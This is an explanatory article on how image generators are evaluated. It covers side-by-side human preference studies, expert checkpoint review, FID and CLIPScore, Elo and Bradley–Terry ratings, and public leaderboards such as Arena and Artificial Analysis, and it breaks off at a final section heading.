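# Human preference and expert review in the evaluation of image generators, and where they mislead

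## Why are people asked to judge generated images?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Before releasing one, developers have to decide whether its pictures look better than those of the last version or a rival, and they mostly do this by asking people. Some are raters who pick between two images. Others are artists and staff who look over large sheets of output, or users who click thumbs up or thumbs down on images they just made. Software can also score images, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

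### From prompt to picture

The prompt is the text a user types. Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from an image of random noise and remove the noise over a series of steps, each of which brings the picture closer to fitting the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. The same model with the same settings, prompt and seed will normally produce the same picture, and a new seed will produce a different one. Other generators build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and the seed fixes the random choices along the way.

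Even a long prompt leaves most of the picture open, so there is no single correct image to compare the output with. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style. They consider it a legitimate creative choice for one result to add a woman on the road and another to add flowers. Because results can vary this much, comparing two models requires many prompts, usually a fixed list called a prompt set, and ideally several seeds for each prompt.

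The model also changes during training, which repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The latest checkpoint is not necessarily the best. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator against a single automatic score, the score kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse.

### Four things that "quality" can mean

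Suppose the country-road prompt produces two images. Image A looks like a photograph taken at dusk, with gold light coming through poplars, and most people would hang it on a wall. But it is not Impressionist, and the wheel of a cart by the roadside merges with the grass. Image B is made of loose dabs of paint, clearly in the requested style, and has no mistakes, but its colours are muddy and few people would find it attractive.

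B is better on prompt alignment, which is how well the image shows what the prompt asked for, while A is better on visual appeal, which is how attractive the image is regardless of the prompt. Fidelity is harder to define. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, define it as how much an image looks like a real photo, which makes little sense for a painting. A looser definition, freedom from defects, works for both images, and B is better by that definition because of the defect in A's cart wheel. Overall preference is which image a person would rather have after weighing everything for themselves. Someone who wants a desktop background would probably choose A, and a lecturer preparing a talk on Monet would choose B.

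Evaluators can separate these meanings by changing the question and what the rater sees. In *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's team measured appeal by hiding the prompt and asking, "Which image is more appealing to you?" For alignment, they showed the prompt and told raters to ignore defects. For overall preference, they asked raters to imagine using the tool and choose the image they would prefer to see. Midjourney v6, a rival commercial generator, led on appeal, while Imagen 3 led on alignment and overall preference.

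The evidence is mixed on how much each quality counts towards the overall verdict. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 people rate pairs of images on six attributes as well as overall. The overall ratings tracked ratings for aesthetics closely, and ratings for whether the requested objects were there much less closely. This is somewhat at odds with the Google result, where the model that led on appeal did not win overall, though the models and the raters differed. Parthasarathy and colleagues used AI researchers as raters, but college students gave similar ratings on a subset.

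The terms used to judge images are not standard either. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), "Real-world Fidelity" covers whether an image respects physical, cultural and factual reality, while quality, aesthetics, alignment and creative generation have separate headings. *EPIC* (2026) has a question on "visual quality" that covers anatomy, lighting, blur and visible artifacts together. A claim of "better quality" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question was asked.

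### What the older automatic measures compute

For most of the past decade the standard score for image generators has been the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a large set of generated images, typically tens of thousands, with a set of real ones. An older image-recognition network, Inception, converts every image into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set one then works out the average list, μ, and a table of how the numbers vary together, Σ. With *r* for real and *g* for generated, the distance is

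$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the two averages move apart, and the second grows as the two sets differ more in spread. Lower scores count as better. When Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise or black rectangles to images, the score rose steadily as they added more.

FID's formula doesn't refer to a prompt or to any single picture, so it cannot be used to choose between images A and B. It rewards resemblance to the reference set, which need not be what people find attractive. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) raised the number of noise-removal steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, from 15 to 50. Scores from ImageReward, a program that predicts human preference, went up, but FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs,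 got worse. Two thirds of the worsening lay along a single direction in the 2,048 numbers, running from cluttered scenes to simple ones with one subject. The distance grew because the extra steps produced simpler compositions, while COCO contains many cluttered scenes.

FID rankings had already differed from human rankings in earlier comparisons. In 2023 Otani and colleagues tested four generators on COCO captions, and CogView2 had the best FID but came third in human ratings of fidelity. In 2024 the Imagen 3 team found that Stable Diffusion XL had a better FID than Imagen 3 (13.2 against 17.2), although raters placed it well behind. They attributed Imagen 3's score to a deliberate shift towards more vivid, stylized pictures.

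Generators have since also scored better on FID than real photographs do. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that real photographs held back from the ImageNet collection score 1.68 against the rest of it. They trained generators directly on this kind of distance and pushed FID below 0.8, where a lower score nominally means closer to real. Raters still chose the real photographs more often than the output of the best generator in the study.

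CLIPScore, the other long-standing measure, does take the text into account. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *CLIPScore* (2021). They built it on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to place a picture and its matching text close together in one space. The score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's vector, with negative values set to zero. They designed it to judge captions for existing photographs, and it agreed with human ratings of those captions better than earlier measures did. Researchers then used it to judge how well generated images match a given text.

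Used this way, CLIP can measure alignment at most, and even there its record is poor. In the 2023 comparison, real photographs scored 0.76 and Stable Diffusion's images 0.78, although people rated the photographs as the better match to their captions. A year later, the Imagen 3 team compared CLIP with human verdicts on 30 pairs of models, and the two agreed on the result (win, loss or tie) in 13. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues compared 12 automatic measures with human alignment scores across eight kinds of prompt. CLIPScore's correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and it did not come first for any kind of prompt, though the images came from fairly old generators. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested models that edited images repeatedly. Over five rounds, the average CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 while human quality scores fell by 44.2%.

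Some newer alignment measures do much better. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, matched people on 24 of the Imagen 3 team's 30 pairings. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes a fair case for automatic scores generally, as a reproducible baseline that researchers often cannot do without when large human studies are impractical. Automatic scoring also takes far less effort. The Imagen 3 team collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people; at the speed Hessel and colleagues reported, one consumer graphics card could run CLIPScore on that many image-text pairs in about an hour and a half.

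### The case for asking people

Some parts of image quality can be checked against a correct answer. If the prompt asks for five apples, anyone can count them, and the Imagen 3 team measured counting this way (their model got 58.6% right). The rater's opinion doesn't matter in such a test, and good enough software could do the job instead.

Appeal is different because it is hard to name any fact, apart from how people respond, that would make one image more attractive than another. An evaluation of appeal therefore has to measure those responses, and an automatic score is trustworthy only if it predicts them. Evaluators who prefer an automatic score still need human data first to check it.

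What this argument does not establish is that any particular group of raters has been a good sample, or has paid attention. People hurry, misread questions and have different tastes. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which Parthasarathy and colleagues write as

$$\alpha = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

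where $p_a$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate to expect by chance. If two raters choosing between two images would agree half the time by luck, and in fact agree three quarters of the time, alpha is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure chance gives 0. On COCO captions, Otani and colleagues got 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment. A low value is awkward to interpret when the subject is taste, because careless raters and careful raters who honestly disagree can produce the same number.

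### Three ways of asking

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two images for the same prompt, without the names of the models, and picks one or sometimes calls a tie. The Imagen 3 team chose this format because scores from 1 to 5 are hard to calibrate across raters. The rater may be a paid worker or a visitor to an arena, a public website where people vote between images from two unnamed models. A large number of choices yields a rating for each model. These ratings mostly support public claims that one model beats another, or that further training helped. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives an arena rating of 1115 for Alibaba's model before a final round of training and 1193 after it. Companies also use arenas to try out models they have not announced. Google's *How Nano Banana got its name* describes how the company put its image model on an arena under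 that code name weeks before acknowledging that the model was Google's.

Expert inspection happens mostly inside the company developing the model. Staff or artists look over a grid of images, usually with prompts in rows and checkpoints in columns, and note whatever strikes them. They may give no scores, only notes and a decision about which checkpoint to keep, train further or release. Sequoia Capital's *How Google’s Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*, a summary of an interview with the model's developers, says they wanted human reviewers because it is nearly impossible to quantify whether an edited picture of you still looks like you. It also mentions testing by in-house artists and reviews by executives. Expert review can be far more formal. Li and colleagues recruited 80 annotators from art academies and had at least three of them review each sample blind against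 a detailed rubric.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let the user who wrote the prompt judge the image. Unlike a hired rater, this user knows what they wanted the image for. They usually see their result without another image to compare it with, and can click either button or ignore both. The developer can store each click with the prompt and the model version, then use the totals for product decisions, such as whether to keep a new version or which kinds of request need work.

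Votes and clicks are also used to train reward models. A reward model, or human preference model, such as ImageReward, takes a prompt and an image and returns a number that predicts how likely people are to choose that image. *Guidance Matters* (2026) describes such models as a response to the failure of FID and CLIP to reflect what people like. Ban and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 million arena votes covering more than 100 generators. A reward model is about as convenient as CLIPScore and reflects people's taste more closely, but its score is still a prediction. When Parthasarathy and colleagues tested several older ones, the best, PickScore, reached a correlation of 0.50 with people's overall ratings. Ban and colleagues had their own, much larger reward model, but still took their headline result from new arena votes.

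## How does a side-by-side comparison become a score?

A single vote between two pictures is very weak evidence of which model is better, because the rater may have unusual taste or the prompt may happen to suit one of the models. Evaluators therefore collect thousands of votes under fixed conditions and combine them into a percentage or a rating. This involves several small decisions, some of which change the result considerably.

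### Running a controlled study

Google's 2024 evaluation of Imagen 3 is a good example because the company published most of the details. The evaluation compared six models: Imagen 3, its predecessor Imagen 2, DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Diffusion XL.

*Imagen 3* lists three published prompt sets that the team used for its questions about overall preference, prompt alignment and visual appeal: GenAI-Bench, with 1,600 prompts from professional designers; DrawBench, with 200; and DALL·E 3 Eval, with 170. Using other people's sets made it harder to pick prompts that favored Google's own model.

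The team then generated images from outside models through their public services, except on the two smaller sets, where it used images that DALL·E 3's developers had released. It ran Imagen 3 in its highest-quality configuration and warned that products built on the model might perform differently. This setup may have favoured Google slightly.

The software hid the models' names and shuffled which model's image appeared on the left for every rating. A bored rater may keep clicking the same side, and if Imagen 3 had always appeared on the left, it would have won or lost all of those ratings. With shuffling, each model wins about half of them.

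The team asked each question separately so that a rater's verdict on one quality would not influence the verdict on another. For overall preference, raters could also answer "I am indifferent". In pilots with long prompts, averaging 136 words, checking every detail of the text against two images was too much work. Since these prompts were captions of existing photographs, the team instead had raters compare the generated images with the original photograph and told them to ignore style and quality.

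The team collected 2,500 ratings for each combination of two models, one question and one prompt set, which it considered a good trade-off between cost and reliability. It spread the ratings evenly over the prompts, so in each combination a GenAI-Bench prompt got one or two ratings and a DrawBench prompt got 12 or 13. The team compared all 15 possible pairs of the six models. With three questions on three prompt sets, plus the test with long captions, that makes 150 combinations and 375,000 ratings, close to the 366,569 the team reported.

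An outside platform chose the raters at random from its pool. They had 71 nationalities, most commonly British, American, South African and Polish. No rater could take part in more than 10% of the studies, and within a study each supplied about 2% of the ratings, or roughly 50. This limits the influence of any one person's taste. But the roughly 2,500 ratings for each pairing came from only about 50 people, so they don't amount to 2,500 independent opinions.

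### Ties, majority votes and "good, same, bad"

The simplest way to summarise the votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, but it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 100 raters compare models A and B, and 45 choose A, 35 choose B and 20 are indifferent. A's win rate is 45% if only outright wins count, 55% if each model gets half of the ties, and about 56% if the evaluator drops the ties. Google's published win rates add up to 100% for each pair, so the team must have split the ties or dropped them, but it did not say which. Leaving out the tie option doesn't solve the problem, because the 20 indifferent raters then have to guess or decide on something trivial.

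The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent compared its new model with others on a "good, same, bad" scale. More than 100 professional evaluators judged the results for 1,000 prompts. Each model got one attempt per prompt, with no cherry-picking. The report gives "relative win rates", a term that normally means the share of "good" verdicts minus the share of "bad" ones. If the report uses the term this way, the new model's 14.10% against its predecessor, HunyuanImage 2.1, is equivalent to an ordinary win rate of about 57% with ties split evenly. Mistaking 14.10% for an ordinary win rate would make it seem that the new model had lost badly.

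In the same study, HunyuanImage 3.0 led the commercial models Seedream 4.0 by 1.17%, Nano Banana by 2.64% and GPT-Image by 5.00%. If each prompt counted once, a 1.17% lead means the model won about 12 more prompts than it lost out of 1,000, which could easily happen by chance. The result supports Tencent's more modest conclusion that the model was comparable to leading commercial ones.

Some laboratories collect several answers for each pair of images and keep only the majority verdict. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used salaried professional assessors, who had to complete training and a test before the main tasks. Three assessors independently judged each pair, answering separate questions about relevance to the prompt, defects, aesthetics and complexity, so a model could win on aesthetics and lose on defects.

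Majority voting filters out individual slips, but it also stretches the win rate. If each assessor has a 60% chance of preferring model A, the chance that at least two out of three prefer it is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

When a majority of three raters decides each comparison, a 60% preference among individuals becomes a win rate of about 65%, and a 70% preference becomes 78%. This makes win rates from majority votes look more decisive than those from single votes, such as Google's, even when the raters' tastes are the same.

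### From win rates to Elo ratings

Fifteen win rates for every question are hard to take in, so evaluators usually convert them into one rating per model. The best-known system is Elo, which comes from chess. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model's predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%.

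On overall preference with GenAI-Bench prompts, Imagen 3 scored 1,098 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 1,047. The exponent is −51/400, or −0.1275, and 10 to that power is about 0.746, so the formula gives 1/1.746, or 57%. Raters actually chose Imagen 3 in 57.8% of these comparisons. The other pairings with Imagen 3 came out like this:

| Opponent of Imagen 3 | Lead in Elo points | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
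|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 51 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| DALL·E 3 | 70 | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Midjourney v6 | 71 | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Imagen 2 | 157 | 71.2% | 69.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 238 | 79.7% | 77.7% |

The ratings summarise these results well. Their largest error in the full set was for DALL·E 3 against Stable Diffusion XL, where they predict a win rate of about 72% for DALL·E 3, but raters chose it 68.1% of the time.

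The formula also helps readers interpret announcements. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported in August that the new model had gained 79 Elo points over MAI-Image-2.5 on a public voting site. That predicts a win rate of about 61% against the older model, a real improvement, though voters would still pick the older model's image nearly four times out of ten.

There are two common ways of getting the ratings from the votes. Classic Elo updates them after every comparison:

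$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K(S - P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ is a step size chosen by whoever runs the system. An unexpected win moves the rating more than an expected one. This makes sense for chess players, who get better or worse over the years. A finished image model normally stays the same, yet its rating depends on $K$ and on the order in which the votes arrived, which is a drawback. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking systems in which Elo's rankings depended heavily on such settings.

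The alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once. It gives every model a strength, $s$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If $s$ equals $10^{R/400}$, dividing the top and bottom by $s_A$ gives exactly the Elo formula. Only the way of finding the ratings differs. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. With these ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The order of the votes doesn't matter, and there is no $K$ to choose. The Michigan researchers thought this could be the best option for large datasets in which comparisons are spread evenly across the models.

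Only the differences between scores affect predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of them. Whoever publishes the scores therefore has to choose a reference level. Google's six ratings average 1,000. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, assigns 1,000 to FLUX.2 [dev], a model with public weights, and scores all other models relative to it. Many leaderboards call their scores "Elo" even when they use a Bradley–Terry fit.

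Ratings also reduce the number of pairs that need to be compared. When Google added newer models in December 2024, it had 11 models, which make 55 possible pairs. The team first compared each new model with the existing Imagen 3 to get a rough rating, then compared each model with only the four rated above it and the four below it. That left 34 pairs. The new Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion XL were not compared directly in this round, so the gap between their ratings depends on results against the models rated between them.

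### What a single rating assumes and hides

The ratings place all models on a single scale from worse to better. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by an even larger margin. Real votes may not follow this pattern, even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, although the winner of each pair actually gets 67% of the votes.

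Google's December 2024 results for visual quality contain a mild cycle. Raters chose Recraft v3 over Midjourney v6 57.6% of the time, Midjourney v6 over the original Imagen 3 51.3% of the time, and the original Imagen 3 over Recraft v3 50.9% of the time. The last two results are close enough to even that the cycle could be an accident. However, the ratings of 1,066 for Midjourney v6 and 1,104 for the original Imagen 3 predict that Midjourney would win about 45% of comparisons between the two, rather than 51.3%. One possible explanation is that Midjourney's style did better against some competitors than others, which a single rating cannot represent.

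The formula also assumes that all the votes come from one group of raters whose tastes don't change. If people who vote in September have different tastes from those who voted in March, the fitted scores blend the two groups' preferences and describe neither group accurately. This matters more for a website that collects votes for years than for a study that lasts a few weeks.

Even when the assumptions hold, a rating doesn't show how much better the winning images were. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time. A may be slightly more attractive on every prompt, so that 60% of raters pick it whatever the subject. Or the models may be equally good on 80% of prompts, while B produces something unusable on the rest. A's win rate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. Both cases produce a rating gap of about 70 points, but the difference between them matters to anyone choosing a model, and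 even more to someone trying to fix B.

If raters can call a tie, reporting ties separately helps somewhat to distinguish a slightly more attractive model from one whose rival fails on a fifth of the prompts. Out of 100 verdicts, the first might get 60 "good" and 40 "bad", and the second 20 "good" and 80 "same". The developer still can't tell from the rating why raters chose as they did. Separate questions about defects, alignment and appeal narrow down the reasons, but to learn more, somebody has to look at the images.

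### Choosing between two images or scoring each one

The obvious alternative to a side-by-side comparison is to show one image at a time and ask for a score from 1 to 5. Google's team avoided this format because some raters score more generously than others. For example, a strict rater might give image A a 3 and image B a 2, while a generous one might give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater sees only A and the generous one sees only B, B gets the higher score. A side-by-side comparison largely removes this problem because each rater judges both images by the same standard. It also captures small differences, since a rater who would give two excellent images a 5 each can still say which is nicer when seeing them together.

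The argument for absolute scores is that a comparison can't show whether either image is good. A model can win 80% of its comparisons because the other models are terrible. In Google's counting test, which scored each image separately, Imagen 3 did best but still got the number of objects wrong on about four in ten prompts. A side-by-side test would have produced the same winner without showing how often it failed.

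Absolute scoring is also easier to extend to new models. Twenty models need 20 sets of scores but form 190 possible pairs, although a fit like Google's doesn't need data on every pair. Adding new models doesn't change the old models' scores, as long as the raters keep to the same standard. A detailed rubric like that of Li and colleagues can help them do so.

Pairwise comparisons seem better for ranking models on appeal, since there is no obvious standard for what an image rated 4 should look like. Single-image judgements are often more useful for assessing defects and counting, and for deciding whether a model is good enough to release. A developer with enough money can collect both kinds of judgement.

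### How public arenas differ from a controlled study

Arena (formerly LMArena) is one of the public arenas. According to its *How It Works*, the visitor types the prompt and learns the models' names only after voting. Visitors can also pick the models themselves, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Like a user clicking thumbs up, an Arena voter usually knows what the picture was for. But Arena lacks much of the control that Google had. Voters are self-selected and can vote as often as they like, whereas Google capped each rater's share. Each pair of models is also compared on a different set of prompts. With enough random pairings, the differences in prompts should mostly even out, but the score still reflects the people who choose to visit such a site and the pictures they ask for.

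Arena examined more than 4 million image prompts. About 43% asked for photorealistic or cinematic pictures and about 10% for 3D work, and one prompt could belong to several categories. Some prompts made no sense as image requests, such as those asking for a text-only résumé or a video, or one that was just a joke about currency trading. Arena used a language model to filter out about 15% of prompts as noise. After this filtering, strong models gained points and weak models lost them.

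To see why this would happen, suppose the better of two models wins 70% of sensible comparisons, but 15% of all votes are coin tosses because the prompt was meaningless. The observed win rate is then 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 50%, or 67%. In Elo terms, the gap shrinks from 147 points to 123, even though the random votes favour neither model.

Artificial Analysis began with a similar set-up. When its image leaderboard launched, the scores drew on more than 45,000 preferences from its own public arena. It has since moved much closer to a controlled study. *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company now writes the prompts and uses a large pool of private evaluators, whom it screens first. Evaluators must spend a minimum time with each image before voting, and they get short hints about what to look for. Each model makes one image per prompt, at its default settings and with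 the same seed, 42.

The two sites also weight requests differently, though neither weighting is wrong. On Arena's overall board, the kinds of picture that visitors request most often count for more. Artificial Analysis samples evenly across ten uses, from advertising to architecture, and nine abilities, such as rendering text or human anatomy. A model that is excellent at portraits and poor at diagrams could therefore do better on Arena than on Artificial Analysis.

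Artificial Analysis changes its prompts monthly. It retires those that no longer resemble what people ask for, and those on which the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. The second rule removes uninformative prompts, but it may also remove prompts on which lower-rated models really are just as good, which makes the remaining votes agree more with the existing ranking.

On both sites, models join and leave, and each new vote can shift all the scores. An arena score is therefore only the latest estimate, whereas the result of a laboratory study is fixed once the comparison ends. Developers could also use the code-named trials of unreleased models tactically.

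### The current leaderboards

In November 2026, Arena's overall image leaderboard had 85 models. These were the top ten, which the table listed by developer:

| Rank | Developer | Score | Possible ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 1,429 ± 5 | 1 | 63,818 |
| 2 | OpenAI | 1,406 ± 13 | 2–4 | 2,697 |
| 3 | OpenAI | 1,398 ± 5 | 2–4 | 63,120 |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1,384 ± 13 | 2–5 | 2,532 |
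| 5 | OpenAI | 1,382 ± 4 | 4–5 | 108,559 |
| 6 | Microsoft AI | 1,330 ± 5 | 6–8 | 41,413 |
| 7 | Google | 1,327 ± 9 | 6–8 | 4,961 |
| 8 | SpaceXAI | 1,318 ± 7 | 6–8 | 9,919 |
| 9 | Reve | 1,301 ± 8 | 9 | 7,893 |
| 10 | SpaceXAI | 1,287 ± 5 | 10 | 36,215 |

The leader's 99-point advantage over the best Microsoft model predicts a win rate of about 64%. Arena uses the margins of error to work out each model's possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole score range lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. The second-placed model's score could be anywhere from 1,393 to 1,419. Only the leader's range is entirely above that, while the third and fourth models' ranges overlap with it, so the second-placed model's rank could be anything from 2 to 4.

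The order near the top was still changing at the end of November. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's results, reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the overall board in 11th place with 1,296 points in the week to 29 November. Arena (2026) has a separate table for art prompts, which does name the models. On 29 November, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led it with 1,422 points, four ahead of GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. A four-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.6%, so the two were practically level.

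OpenAI also led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in a version covering models released up to September 2026. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1,195 ± 9 and GPT Image 2.5 Flare scored 1,189 ± 9, too close to separate. GPT Image 2 followed at 1,171 ± 9, then SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 at 1,153 ± 11 and MAI-Image-2.6 at 1,148 ± 10. These are 95% intervals, which Artificial Analysis warns may be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats every vote as independent.

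The margins also don't account for changes in the voters, prompts and opponents. On 16 December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked an OpenAI model first, with a score of 1,264 ± 7 after 8,871 votes. By 9 January, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026) listed apparently the same model at 1,243 ± 5 after 30,369 votes, a range that does not overlap with the earlier one. Early scores therefore deserve more caution than their margins suggest, including those of the two OpenAI models in the November table with fewer than 3,000 votes each.

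Scores from different boards are not comparable, and sometimes neither are scores from the same board. GPT Image 2 scored 1,339 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, when the public still voted, and 1,171 on a later one. The scale had changed, so the lower score does not mean that the model got worse. But the order of the models changed too. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 and GPT Image 1.5 were tied at 1,265 in the earlier version. In the later one, HiDream had 1,020 and GPT Image 1.5 had 1,105, a gap that predicts HiDream would win only 38% of their comparisons. The voters had changed between the two versions, and the prompts and perhaps the software behind the models may have as well, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone why HiDream fell behind.

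## How do developers choose among checkpoints by looking?

Arena votes arrive when a model is nearly finished, but developers have to choose among checkpoints well before that. A single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and running a study as large as Google's on each one would delay the work too long. Instead, someone on the team generates a large sheet of images and looks through it.

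### The checkpoint grid

Developers fix a list of prompts, with one or two seeds for each, and run every checkpoint on the same list. They then arrange the images in a grid with one column per checkpoint, typically in order of age. They can read along a row to see how one picture changed during training, or down a column to spot a checkpoint's tendencies, such as lighting every face from the left.

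With a fixed seed, two checkpoints from the same run start from the same noise and often produce similar compositions. If both images show the same woman in the same chair, the reviewer can compare her left hand in each. If the prompt or seed changes, the hand may be hidden in one of them. *PID adds sparkles and age lines to portraits*, a 2026 user report on the image-processing model PiD, describes a similar problem. Changing the prompt seemed to reduce the glitter and wrinkles on faces by about 29%, but the user considered the figure uncertain because the new prompt had also changed the composition.

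In *Playground v2.5*, Li, Kamko and colleagues (2024) give one of the few published accounts of a developer using grids. They wanted their model to make fewer mistakes with people, and worked on faces, eyes, hair and lighting because of users' requests and complaints. They assembled candidate training sets with the help of user ratings, trained models on them, and compared the models by looking at grids from a fixed list of prompts. Afterwards, they ran a formal test in which users of the company's product compared images side by side. At least seven people saw each pair, and a 4–3 split counted as a tie. These users favoured the new model over Stable Diffusion XL by 4.8 to 1.

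Automatic scores are still useful during training. Li, Kamko and colleagues checked FID from time to time, using a reference set of attractive Midjourney images, to see whether it was falling. In *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models*, engineers at the photo-editing company Photoroom say they track a few metrics from checkpoint to checkpoint as a practical scoreboard, though they concede that none is a perfect proxy for perceived quality. It is sensible to use the scores to discard the obviously bad checkpoints and have people look at the rest.

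The best checkpoint can differ from one subject to another. *ViCo* (2023) presents a method for training a generator to depict one particular object. Its main results all use the checkpoint at 400 training steps, which was generally the best, but for some objects the images followed the prompt more closely at 300 steps. *ViCo* therefore recommends that users save several checkpoints and pick one for each object. A company that ships a single model to all its users can't do that, so it has to decide which subjects matter most.

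### What people see that a score misses

The most common complaint about generated pictures is probably the "AI look", which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the 2025 announcement of a model built with the company Krea, calls oversaturated textures a known issue and presents the new model as a way to avoid them. Waxy skin in one portrait can pass for flattering light, but it is hard to miss across a sheet of forty. It should have little effect on CLIPScore, since each image is still a portrait of the person in the prompt.

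How much colour is too much depends on who is looking and when. In early 2024, Li, Kamko and colleagues were worried about too little colour. Stable Diffusion XL produced muted colours and could not produce a plain black background. They attributed this to the noise used in training, which even at its strongest left a trace of the original picture, and they trained their own model from scratch with a different noise schedule to get more vivid results. Less than a year and a half later, Black Forest Labs was advertising a model as less saturated.

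Malformed hands are less a matter of taste. Lee, Millon and colleagues report in *Krea 2 Technical Report* (2026) that when they trained Krea's model to score well on attractiveness and prompt alignment alone, it could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. People saw these faults immediately, but general-purpose vision-language models, which the team had considered as judges, often missed them. The team then trained a separate model to detect them.

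Automatic quality filters can also penalize images that are fine. Lee and colleagues point out that a filter may mark down a blurry image even when the blur is a deliberate artistic choice. A reviewer who has the prompt can usually tell that, for example, a cyclist was supposed to be blurred.

Side-by-side comparisons are particularly bad at revealing a narrowing range of styles. The rater sees one image from each model, so a model that produces the same amber-lit face for every portrait prompt can keep winning. A grid with several seeds per prompt exposes the repetition. Lee and colleagues had this problem with their prompt expander, a language model that rewrites short prompts into detailed ones for the generator. It tended to settle on one safe style. They added a score for how much the images from one prompt differed, and found that variety quickly collapsed if they gave that score too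 little weight.

In both the finger and style cases, software could catch the fault once people had recognised it and built a measure for it. Looking at images is most useful for finding faults nobody has thought to measure yet.

Looking at samples is much less useful for estimating how common a fault is. Suppose a checkpoint malforms hands in 5% of its pictures of people. A reviewer who looks at 20 such pictures has a 36% chance of seeing no bad hands (0.95 to the power of 20), and needs 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes several hundred pictures per checkpoint.

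Developers may see a fault without being able to tell what caused it. The user who noticed the wrinkles then measured very fine texture in the output of three PiD checkpoints, using one prompt and seed. On portraits, the suspect checkpoint measured 129 times the baseline, and the others at most 31 times. But only the suspect checkpoint worked with Krea 2, so the user could not tell from the measurements whether the checkpoint or Krea 2 was responsible. A grid has the same weakness if two things change from one column to the next.

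### Keep, merge or retrain

After looking through the grid, the team may keep the best checkpoint and throw the rest away, or stop training early because the later columns are getting worse. Lee and colleagues found that preference tuning could push their model away from what it had learned earlier, causing fine-grained artifacts in the later stages.

Sometimes one checkpoint is best at photographs and another at illustration. The team can then merge them by combining their weights, in the simplest case by averaging. Krea trained separate checkpoints for different visual domains and merged them into a generalist. Merging became less effective towards the end of training because the checkpoints' improvements began to conflict.

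If every column has the same fault, the team has to change the training. Krea's early model tended to produce flat-coloured backgrounds and odd borders, so the team filtered out the training images that encouraged them. To correct the excess saturation and strange textures in earlier checkpoints, the team trained the model further on a small, hand-picked set of beautiful images. The team could have detected a problem from a low win rate, but it needed to know what the pictures looked like to choose between these two remedies.

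### Who does the looking

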